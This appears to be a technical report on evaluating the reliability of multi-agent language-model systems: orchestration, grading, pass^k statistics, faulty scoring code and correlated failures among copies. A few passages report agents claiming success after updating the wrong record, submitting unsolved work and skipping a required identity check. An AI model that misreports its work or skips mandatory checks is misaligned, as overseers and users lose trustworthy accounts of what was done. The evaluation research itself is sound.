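# Evaluating the reliability of multi-agent systems built from a single base model

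## How one model directs copies of itself, and what reliability means there

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents work on one job. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads what it has so far, calls a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the result, and repeats until it stops. In many of these systems, every agent runs on the same base model, meaning the same trained weights. One copy plans the job, starts other copies to do the parts, and combines their results.

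The groups can be large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 model and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. The K2.6 figures come from a company blog and product material, so they show the scale Moonshot advertises but little about how well the groups work. To judge how well they work, an evaluator first has to know what happens inside a single job.

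### One job from request to answer

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such system, the Research feature of Anthropic's Claude, in unusual detail. The worked example is a request for a list of companies that make AI agents.

The request goes to a lead agent, the orchestrator, which plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the Research system cuts off whatever exceeds 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Without the saved copy, the lead agent could lose its plan partway through the job.

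Next the orchestrator starts several sub-agents, typically three to five at a time, and writes each a brief. A good brief contains an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the sub-agent's task. Each sub-agent then searches in its own context window. After every search, it assesses the quality of the results, looks for gaps and rewrites its next query. Finally, it returns a condensed finding, here a list of companies, while the dozens of pages behind that list stay out of the orchestrator's context.

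In the 2025 version, the orchestrator waits for the whole batch of sub-agents to finish. It cannot steer a sub-agent during a search, the sub-agents cannot coordinate with each other, and one slow search delays the whole process. The orchestrator then combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If it does, it changes its strategy or starts new sub-agents. When it has enough, the report and the documents go to another agent, the CitationAgent, which finds the passage that supports each claim before the user gets the answer.

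A run is one pass from request to answer, and its trace is the record of its messages, tool calls and results. When users complained that the agents were missing obvious information, Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool until they recorded full traces in production. The scaffolding, which many papers call the harness, is everything around the model that shapes the run, including the prompts, search tools, memory, delegation rules, retries and checkpoints.

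The CitationAgent is close to being a verifier, an agent or program inside the system that checks work before passing it on. A full verifier accepts work or rejects it with reasons, and the agent that produced the rejected work tries again. The CitationAgent is described only as attaching sources, not as sending reports back for repair. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier is only as good as its criteria, and that one told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it gets. A grader also checks work, but it sits outside the system and scores the finished run for the evaluator, and the system never sees the score.

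### The early failures

The first versions of Claude's Research feature sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query, kept looking for sources that did not exist, or had agents distracting one another with constant updates. These failures had little to do with Claude's ability to search the web.

Delegation is the clearest case. At first the orchestrator was allowed to write short briefs, such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent researched the automotive chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. None of the three had obviously misread the brief, which allowed all of these readings. The orchestrator had divided the work badly, and an evaluator who looked at the searches one by one could easily have missed this.

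Anthropic responded mostly by changing the prompts. It specified what the orchestrator must include in a brief and how much effort to assign to each kind of request: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research. Such rules can change a system's behaviour without changing the model's weights. They can also have unintended effects, because small changes to the orchestrator can alter the sub-agents' behaviour unpredictably.

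Trained orchestrators can also misjudge when to delegate. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, used reinforcement learning to teach an orchestrator to start sub-agents. Training can result in what the team calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself. A bonus for starting sub-agents counters this but can lead the orchestrator to start many of them without dividing the task sensibly. The team therefore added a reward for finished subtasks, and reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training so that the orchestrator was ultimately rewarded for the quality of the final result.

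### Same family, same weights

The version of Research that Anthropic reported on used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 for the workers. It beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. The two models belong to the same family but have different weights, so findings about this system apply only partly to systems built from a single base model.

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Jiawei Xu and colleagues (2026) describe each agent by its base model, prompt and tools. Under their strict definition, a system is homogeneous if all its agents have the same base model and heterogeneous otherwise. They say most current multi-agent systems are homogeneous.

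Some products run copies of one model for some tasks and different models for others. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can delegate work to a general-purpose sub-agent, which by default runs on the same model as the main conversation, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. This is the strict case. But Claude Code also has a small helper that runs on the cheaper Haiku model, and its code-searching sub-agent may switch to Opus when the main conversation runs on Fable, depending on how the user connects. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, defines its systems as ones where the orchestrator picks a role, a base model, tools and a local context for each sub-agent during the run, so nobody can know beforehand which models will take part.

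During Kimi K2.5's training, only the orchestrator kept learning. Its sub-agents ran on smaller models at first, and then on frozen earlier versions of the model, so the copies had a common ancestry but different weights. An evaluator should therefore identify each agent's model and version from the trace or the configuration, not from the product's name.

### Four ways to connect the agents

Each agent is a copy of the same base model, but designers still have to choose which agents can send messages to which others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, groups the common arrangements into four types.

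In a system of independent workers, several agents each work on the task alone and send their output to an aggregator. In the study, the aggregator joins these outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so any gain must come from the parallel work itself.

A central orchestrator sends parts of the job to workers, collects their results and can repeat this over several rounds. The workers have no contact with each other. Research follows this arrangement. It gives one agent an overview of the whole job and a chance to catch mistakes, but everything has to pass through that agent. In Anthropic's example of a code review, the security sub-agent finds a flaw in the login system that also affects the architecture sub-agent's work. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on, and important details tend to get lost after a few such handoffs.

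In a peer exchange, no agent is in charge. Each agent can message every other, and they debate over several rounds until they reach a consensus. Five peers need ten connections, compared with five for an orchestrator directing five agents, and each peer must also keep the history of the debate.

A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator and adds limited contact between workers. Production systems often do this, for instance by using an orchestrator for the overall job and a shared document or database for one part where the agents need each other's findings. Shared stores introduce a new failure in which one agent writes a finding, another responds, the first responds to that, and the two keep using tokens without making progress.

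What an evaluator should check first depends on how the agents are arranged. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) identifies a risk in each of three arrangements. A coordinator at the hub can become a single point of failure. In a dense network, peers can reinforce a false consensus even though the system appears to have plenty of backups. In a chain, each agent passes its summary to the next, and some evidence is lost at every step.

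### Why builders use one model, and what follows for an evaluator

Using several agents is appealing largely because each has its own context window. A sub-agent can read fifty pages and return one paragraph. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of a single agent doing five independent subtasks one after another. By the fifth, the model's working memory still holds every token from the first four. Dividing the work among agents avoids that and saves time. In Research, running sub-agents and tool calls in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

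None of this requires the agents to share a base model, but sharing one makes the system easier to build. A builder who mixes models has to decide which one suits each role, on top of writing the prompts, assigning the tools and designing the routing. Xu and colleagues observe that many tools that automate workflow design fall back on a single model for this reason. A single model also simplifies maintenance. Pan and colleagues hold that any change to a model, prompt or tool requires retesting the parts it affects, and with one base model there is only one model version to track. The main reason to mix models is cost, since a smaller model can do routine subtasks for less.

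Agents that share a base model can differ only in their instructions, their tools, the context they are given and their position in the system. Xu and colleagues use this to prove that one model in a single conversation can replace a homogeneous system if it receives each agent's prompt in turn, along with the context that agent would have seen. Because the model then receives the same input at every step, the two set-ups produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities, provided that the tools behave deterministically, that the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and the tool results, and that the model's sampling is deterministic or uses the same random numbers.

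The proof applies less to a system like Research than it might seem to, because each sub-agent there has a context that the others never see. Separate contexts give the copies some independence, since one sub-agent cannot pick up a mistake by reading another's context. But every copy still has the same weaknesses in its weights. Anthropic's human testers found that the early Research agents consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank high in search engines, over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. Another sub-agent with the same habit would probably have brought back more of the same, but adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. The same worry applies when one copy reviews another's work, because, according to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), two instances of one model share their blind spots.

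### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether a system can do a task at all. Reliability covers what a user needs to know before depending on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four aspects, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Consistency is whether the system succeeds again on the next attempt, robustness is whether its performance declines gradually when conditions get worse, predictability is whether it signals doubt when it is likely to be wrong, and safety is how much harm it does when it fails.

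To measure consistency, they estimate the success rate $p$ for each task over repeated runs and compute $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because its user at least knows what to expect. Four successes in five give 0.36, and an even split gives 0. Because an agent that always fails can get a perfect score, the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

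The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks: GAIA, 165 tasks for a general assistant, and 26 verified customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Over that period accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some attempts but not others. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, but on GAIA their confidence was not noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

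These were single agents, tested with only one scaffolding per benchmark, and a different scaffolding might have produced a different profile. Most models coped well with injected tool failures, but many were sensitive to rewordings of the request that didn't change its meaning. This sensitivity matters for systems with sub-agents because an orchestrator writes new briefs in every run, so its sub-agents may receive differently worded requests even when the user's request is identical.

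The other aspects of reliability also take a particular form when copies work together. If one in five searches times out, a robust system marks the gap in its report instead of returning one that looks complete. A sub-agent's warning that its only source is weak helps the user only if the orchestrator includes it in the summary. How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant under such supervision and still be unacceptable running alone.

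Any reliability figure also needs a statement of what counts as failure, under what conditions, and on what evidence. Pan and colleagues treat a claim that lacks one of these as meaningless. They count a system as succeeding when it recognises that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person, and as failing when it reaches the right answer by an invalid argument. The second rule is strict, and users would reasonably disagree with it for many jobs. The Kimi Team observe that a correct final answer from a multi-agent system does not guarantee that the sub-agents' work was free of errors. The rule is easier to justify for such systems, because errors that cancel out in one run may not do so in the next.

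Even parts that are good by this standard can add up to a mediocre whole. Suppose a research job has six parts, and all of them must go right: a plan, three searches, a synthesis and a citation pass. Each succeeds 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.735,$$

or about 74%. Roughly one job in four fails, although no part fails more than one time in twenty. To bring the whole job up to 95%, each part would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time.

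Multiplying the six rates is valid only if the parts fail independently, which Pan and colleagues say evaluators should not assume without support. Without that assumption, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 70%, if no two parts ever fail on the same job, to 95%, if they always fail together. Copies of one model probably tend to fail together. That helps when every part is needed, because the failures fall on fewer jobs, but it hurts when one copy is meant to catch another's mistakes.

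The 74% figure also leaves out two things that happen in real runs. An orchestrator can order another search when one returns nothing, which raises the success rate. The rate falls when results that each pass their own test don't fit together. In the semiconductor example, all three sub-agents could have searched well and still left the orchestrator with two accounts of 2025, one of 2021, and no sensible division of the subject.

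## Scoring a run and repeating it

In the semiconductor job, a grader that read only the final report would probably have marked it down without finding the cause, while one that read only the three searches might have passed them all. An evaluator therefore has to score a run at several levels. The evaluator also has to repeat the run, because a system that succeeds on one attempt can fail on the next.

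### What to score

The final result matters most, since it is what the user gets. When the system changes something, such as a booking or a file, the result is the state it leaves behind. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, including refunds, insurance claims and changes to hotel bookings. Each task starts from a known database, and a language model plays the customer. When the run ends, programs compare the database with the changes the task required. A wrong, missing or extra change fails the run, but any sequence of tool calls that produces the right state passes.

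An agent's statement that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it succeeded. In some failed Thinkingbox-Bench runs, the agent updated the wrong record and then reported success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

Checking a run against a list of expected steps can fail a good run, because many different paths can be valid. Anthropic found that, from the same starting point, one agent might search three sources and another ten, or two agents might reach the same answer with different tools. For long jobs, Anthropic recommends checking whether specific changes have happened at a few checkpoints, rather than validating every step in between.

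Some steps are required regardless of the outcome, though. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a reference number. The caller was the real customer, so nobody was harmed, but a fraudster could use the same shortcut. An evaluator should search the trace for mandatory and forbidden actions without prescribing the agent's other steps.

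In an orchestrated system, the way the orchestrator divides the work needs its own score. There is no single correct division, so it makes more sense to score a division's properties than to compare it with a reference answer. Coverage is whether every part of the request appears in some brief. Duplication is how much the briefs, and later the searches, overlap. Clarity is whether two careful readers would understand a brief to mean the same task, and a grader can check for the elements that Anthropic requires in a brief. All of this except the overlap in searches can be scored before any sub-agent starts, so testing it takes little compute.

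Graders should score a sub-agent's return against its brief, because the sub-agent usually never saw the user's request. The sub-agent that researched the car-chip crisis of 2021 may deserve a pass if it followed its brief, and the failure would then count against the orchestrator. To score the synthesis, a grader needs both the returns and the final report, so that it can check for claims the orchestrator added and warnings it dropped.

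Evaluators should report token use with every score, because a change to the orchestrator that raises the success rate may do so only by making the system use more tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

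Averaging these scores into one number would let good delegation make up for a wrong answer. The final result decides whether a run passed, and the lower-level scores help explain why. A failing safety score may need to override the others. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the industry consortium MLCommons, proposes that a system below a minimum safety standard should get no reliability certificate, however high its average performance. It also limits any reliability claim to one exact deployment, defined by the model version, the harness, the tools, and the rules for which agent may delegate to which.

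### A language model as grader

A program can compare two databases, but it cannot easily judge a research report. For Research, Anthropic gave this job to a language model with a rubric of five criteria:

- factual accuracy: whether the claims match the sources
- citation accuracy: whether the cited sources support the claims attached to them
- completeness: whether the report covers every aspect of the request
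- source quality: whether the agents preferred primary sources to weaker secondary ones
- tool efficiency: whether they used the right tools a reasonable number of times

Anthropic tried using several graders to score separate components, but found that a single call with a single prompt, which returned scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail, was the most consistent and the closest to human judgement. It worked especially well when the question had a clear answer, such as which three drug companies have the largest research budgets. Anthropic reports this from experience and gives no figures for the agreement. The rubric has no criterion for the division of work, so if two sub-agents duplicated each other's work, this would show up, if at all, as low tool efficiency or a gap in the report.

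Human testers found invented answers to unusual queries, system failures, and the preference for content farms, all of which the automated evaluation had missed. Anthropic does not say whether the rubric already included source quality when the testers noticed the content farms. If it did, the grader missed the problem despite having the right criterion, which would not be surprising, since a bias in choosing sources is easier to see across fifty reports than in one. A grader that runs on the same base model as the agents may also miss the same problems they do.

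To find out whether a model grader can be trusted, an evaluator compares its verdicts with a person's, and the obvious statistic can mislead. Jarmak works through a case with 100 outputs. The person and the model both pass 85 and both fail 5. On the other 10 they disagree, five in each direction. They agree on 90%, which sounds good. But each of them passes 90 outputs out of 100, and two graders who handed out passes at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

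$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the ten outputs that the person marked as failures, the model passed five. A grader that misses half of the failures makes a system look more reliable than it is.

A random sample of outputs may contain too few defects for this comparison. If 2% of a system's outputs are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak proposes taking equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective outputs instead, 40 of each in the example, and then reweighting the results to match the real mix.

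### When the scoring program is wrong

Programs that score runs can be wrong as well, and their errors are harder to notice because people don't expect a program to make judgement calls. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) audits the scoring of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that the Princeton group also used. The agent passes if it leaves the database in the same state as a reference solution would and its replies contain the required information.

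To make this comparison, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database, carries out the reference solution in it, and leaves the result there. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own scores, because the function returns the correct verdict and τ-bench's software never reads the database again. But Chen's software scored each run separately after the session had ended. By then the database already held the result of the reference solution, so the function compared that result with itself, and an agent that did nothing except say goodbye passed the database check.

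Chen had 4,320 recorded runs, covering 30 retail tasks, four agents, six models playing the customer, two customer languages and three repetitions. The recorded success rate was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database. The original labels were wrong for 1,244 runs (29% of the total), all of them failures labelled as successes. The replay seems trustworthy because all 33,402 tool responses matched the originals character for character.

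The error also distorted the comparison between agents. Correcting it lowered each agent's score by between 24.0 and 33.6 points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.3 points, well within the noise. After the correction, it trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 15.6.

Chen built eight checks for faults of this kind and tested them by inserting seven classes of defect into scoring functions. The checks caught 54 of the 57 defective versions that behaved differently from the correct one. In the three they missed, each from a different setting, the scoring function suppressed its own error messages. Several of the checks take almost no effort. They confirm that scoring a finished run twice gives the same verdict, that the database still holds what the agent left in it after the run, that the reference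 solution passes, and that a run that accomplishes nothing fails. Chen could not apply the method to a second benchmark because outside software could not reconstruct its reference end state.

An evaluator of an orchestrated system could add a run in which every sub-agent returns an empty result. If that run passes, either the grader is faulty or the task does not need the sub-agents.

Even with the scoring repaired, the results depended on the configuration. Chen translated the agent's company policy, tool descriptions and error messages from English into Chinese. In the all-English version, 9.8% of runs collapsed, meaning the agent gave at least five nearly empty replies in a row without calling a tool. With only the tool descriptions in Chinese, 0.65% collapsed, and the success rate rose by 9.6 points (95% interval 5.1 to 14.2). Switching the customer's language from English to Chinese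 raised one agent's collapse rate from 6.5% to 13.2% in the retail tasks but lowered it from 9.7% to 4.3% in the airline tasks.

The agents really did behave differently, so these are not scoring errors. But they make it risky to attribute a score to the model alone when it also depends on the scaffolding and the test set-up. Chen is cautious about the sizes of the effects, partly because the English baseline was collected earlier and the provider may have changed the models in between. Pan and colleagues list other reasons agent rankings shift, including the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge.

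Sometimes the task is faulty. The Princeton group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Measured accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks, and the agents' confidence matched their results better. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and is sure of its answer gets marked as overconfident.

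### Success at least once and success every time

Once the grader works, the next step is to run each task several times and summarise the results with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced, is the probability that all k succeed. With k = 1, both are the ordinary success rate.

Pass@k suits jobs where something can pick out a good attempt, as when a programmer generates ten versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests. If every attempt reaches a user, pass^k is more suitable, because a customer who receives a wrong refund isn't helped if another attempt would have been right.

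Suppose a system attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The evaluator computes this for each task and then averages over the tasks. For example, if four of a task's five runs succeed, its estimated pass^4 is 1/5, because only one of the five ways to pick four runs leaves out the failure.

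Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that raising the observed success rate to the power k gives estimates of pass^k that are too high on average. Here, that method gives 0.8⁴, or 0.41. It amounts to allowing the same run to be drawn more than once, so a single success can be counted as several. The bias can be large with few runs. If a system's true success rate on a task is 50%, its true pass^4 is 0.0625, but over many evaluations of five runs each, this method would average 0.144, more than twice as much.

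Averaging the success rates first and then taking the power is another mistake, because it hides how the failures are spread. Take two systems that both succeed on 75% of runs. System A succeeds 75% of the time on every task. System B always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. Then

$$\text{pass}^4_A = 0.75^4 \approx 0.32, \qquad \text{pass}^4_B = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.5^4 \approx 0.53.$$

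If only one of four attempts has to succeed and successes can be recognised, A is slightly better, with a pass@4 of 99.6% against B's 96.9%. If all four attempts must succeed, B is much better, and the difference grows with k because A's score falls towards zero while B's falls towards one half. B is also easier to manage if its operators can tell which half a new task belongs to.

Real systems tend to resemble B, with failures concentrated on some tasks. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024 and had a pass^8 of 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

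Much newer models still score far lower when they have to succeed on every repeat of a task. Li and colleagues ran each of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The gap between the two models was therefore about 9 points on a single attempt but about 30 points when all 20 attempts had to succeed. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so it was capable of most of them but reliable on few.

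It helps to sort tasks by how consistently the system solves them, as well as averaging the scores. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides them into tasks that an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. A task the system never solves suggests a missing ability, a missing tool or a broken task. The tasks it sometimes solves are the actual reliability problem, and they give an evaluator successful and failed traces of the same task to compare. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, shows how much consistency can vary within one benchmark. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

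### What Princeton measured, and what carries over

Pass^k measures how often success repeats, but not whether the system took the same steps, used the same amount of resources or detected its own errors. Rabanser and colleagues tried to assess these too in the reliability evaluation of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They divide reliability into four aspects and score these with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

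The researchers ran every task on GAIA and the cleaned τ-bench five times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero for every model that supported it. Results still varied because the order of calculations on busy servers can change slightly, and a small difference early in a run can grow. They then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each request, with tool failures injected at a probability of 0.2, and with altered data formats and tool names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence.

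The measure of outcome consistency is $(2p-1)^2$, as described earlier. Two other measures compare the actions in each pair of runs, one by how often each kind of action occurred and the other by their order. Resource consistency is $e^{-\mathrm{CV}}$, where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of resource use divided by its mean. If the standard deviation of token use is half the mean, the score is about 0.61. Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability is based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result.

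The safety score combines how often an agent breaks rules with how severe the violations are, and a language model judges both. The Princeton group keeps this score out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would otherwise have an excellent average.

Reliability lagged behind accuracy partly because agents did not become much more consistent. They tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Token use varied widely, most of all on GAIA. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* add that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

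Part of the lag may come from how consistency is measured. If the old model never solved a task and a better one solves it half the time, the consistency score falls from 1 to 0, although no user would prefer the old model. Models gaining new abilities should pass through this stage on many tasks. The finding that current agents are inconsistent still holds, but this is a reason to read the trend alongside pass^k, which cannot fall when the success rate on every task rises.

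The group leaves multi-agent systems to future work. Measures that need only the outcome of a run apply to these systems directly: outcome consistency, accuracy under disturbance, total cost, and the match between the final answer's stated confidence and its correctness. Measures of rule violations also apply if the evaluator counts a violation by any agent against the whole run.

Measures of action sequences need to be computed separately for each agent. When three sub-agents search in parallel, the order of their actions in the combined trace depends partly on which website responds first, and a sequence measure would count differences in that order as inconsistency. Splitting the trace by agent solves this but makes it necessary to match sub-agents across runs, which is difficult because one run may have three and the next five, with differently worded briefs. The most workable approach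 seems to be to compare the orchestrator's plans across runs first, and then compare only the sub-agents with equivalent briefs.

Evaluators should also measure confidence both for each sub-agent's return and for the final answer. Otherwise they can't tell whether a sub-agent missed its own mistake or the orchestrator ignored a warning. They should test rewordings of the sub-agents' briefs as well as the user's request. If each tool call has a fixed probability of a fault, a system that makes ten times as many calls will have about ten times as many faults, so a comparison with a single agent should report the number of faults per run along with the probability.

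### How many tasks and how many runs

A second run is an independent sample only if the first run doesn't affect it. Li and colleagues reset the database and open a separate tool session for every attempt, so that no records, cached results or side effects carry over. An orchestrated system has more places where information can leak between runs, including saved plans, shared documents and the sub-agents' memories. The configuration also has to stay fixed, because if a prompt is edited partway through, the later runs test a different system.

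More runs and more tasks reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of a measured success rate, for M tasks with N runs each, as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{q}{N}\right).$$

Here $\tau^2$ is how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and $q$ is the average chance variation between runs of the same task. Extra runs of each task shrink only the second term. Running 20 tasks a thousand times each would show almost exactly how well the system does on those 20, but not how well it would do on a new task.

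Suppose the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Milletarì and Kundu's own simulation. Then $\tau^2$ is 1/12 and $q$ is 1/6, and a budget of 500 runs gives these results:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.4 points |
| 25 | 20 | 6.1 points |

The best way to estimate only the average success rate is to run as many different tasks as possible once each. But one run per task cannot measure consistency, and estimating pass^k requires at least k runs of each task. A hundred tasks with five runs each is a reasonable compromise for a system that has to work several times in a row. A system that succeeds in all twenty runs of a task may still fail it occasionally, and measuring such rare failures requires different methods.

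A small test is enough when the effects are large. Anthropic began with about 20 queries, when one prompt change could raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. Twenty queries can be enough to detect a jump of that size, but they have almost no chance of detecting an improvement of three percentage points.

A comparison between two systems is much more precise when both attempt the same tasks. Task difficulty shifts both scores in the same direction, so taking the difference on each task removes most of this shared variation. Milletarì and Kundu compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on the 104 booking tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench. The success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, each with a standard error of a little over 3 points. If the two measurements were independent, the 9.3-point gain would have a standard error of about 4.8 points and might be due to chance. They report a standard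 error of 1.1 points for the paired difference.

That smaller figure is about what chance variation between runs would produce alone, so it supports a claim about these 104 tasks. A claim about booking tasks in general needs a wider margin because the gain was uneven, with 62 tasks improving and 24 getting worse. Chen computes the average difference for each task and bases the interval on how those differences vary from task to task. This method is safer when the evaluator wants to know how a change will work on tasks outside the test.

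The same pairing works for consistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two systems differ. Suppose that with a new orchestrator prompt, the system starts succeeding every time on 12 tasks and stops doing so on 3 others. If the change made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The test doesn't capture partial progress, such as a task that goes from no successes to four in five, so the paper also compares the number of successes on each task.

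Counting sub-agents as separate samples is the most likely way to overstate the evidence from an orchestrated system. A run with five sub-agents produces five results, but they all come from one plan. If the orchestrator's plan is based on a misreading of the request, all five can be wrong. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) examines a similar error in tests of coding agents, where software puts the number of unit tests into the pass@k formula in place of the number of attempts. In its example, two agents each submit only one program, which passes 40% of its tests. The agent with ten tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and the agent with five tests gets 1.0. Putting the number of sub-agents into the formula would similarly make the score depend on how many the orchestrator started.

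Counting repeated runs as if they were new tasks makes the standard error too small. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3. A system with five sub-agents, run five times on each of 20 tasks, produces 500 sub-agent returns that an evaluator can score, but there are still only 20 tasks. The returns are useful for finding which part of the system fails. To estimate the margin of error, Li and colleagues resample whole tasks, each with all of its runs. The sub-agents' returns should stay grouped with the run that produced them.

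## Measuring whether the copies fail together

The outputs of one run should be analyzed as a group, partly because the copies that wrote them may share the same weaknesses. When copies fail on the same items, a vote or a second opinion adds little, and an evaluator can measure how much it adds.

### Running the copies on the same items

The evaluator gives several copies the same set of items. Each copy works alone in a fresh context, with the prompt, tools and temperature it would have in the real system. The copies must not exchange messages during the test, because an error that one passes to another would look like a weakness they share. For each item, the evaluator records whether each copy got it right. If each copy fails on a share $f$ of the items, and two copies fail together on a share $b$, their error correlation is

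$$r = \frac{b - f^2}{f(1-f)}.$$

The term $f^2$ is how often both copies would fail if their failures were independent. A correlation of 0 means the failures are independent, and 1 means both copies always fail on the same items. When the copies have different error rates, the evaluator can use the Pearson correlation between their right-or-wrong scores on each item. With more than two copies, the evaluator averages the correlation over all pairs.

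Suppose two copies each fail on 20 of 100 items. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on about 4. If they fail together on 12, the correlation between their failures is $r = (0.12 - 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5$. When one copy fails, the other then also fails 60% of the time instead of 20%.

Agreement differs from shared failure because copies also agree when they are both right. The two copies in this example are both right on 72 items and both wrong on 12, so their results match on 84% of items, but they would match on 68% even if their failures were independent. Two independent copies that are each right 95% of the time would match on 90.5% of items simply because both are usually right.

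Running several copies on identical input is the same as repeating a run, so data from repeated runs are enough to measure whether the copies fail together. In Milletarì and Kundu's notation, where $\tau^2$ is the variation in success rate between tasks and $q$ is the chance variation between runs, the error correlation $r$ is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+q)$. For System A from the previous section, which is equally reliable on every task, $r$ is 0. For System B, it is one third. B's runs fail independently on any single task, but their errors are correlated across the whole set because they all fall on the same half of the tasks.

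So $r$ depends on the items as well as the model. A test that mixes trivial and impossible items will show a high correlation for almost any model. For comparison, the evaluator also needs to run other models of similar accuracy on the same items and compute the correlation between models. If copies of one model correlate at 0.7 and different models at 0.4, some items are hard for all the models, and the difference of 0.3 roughly reflects weaknesses specific to the copied model.

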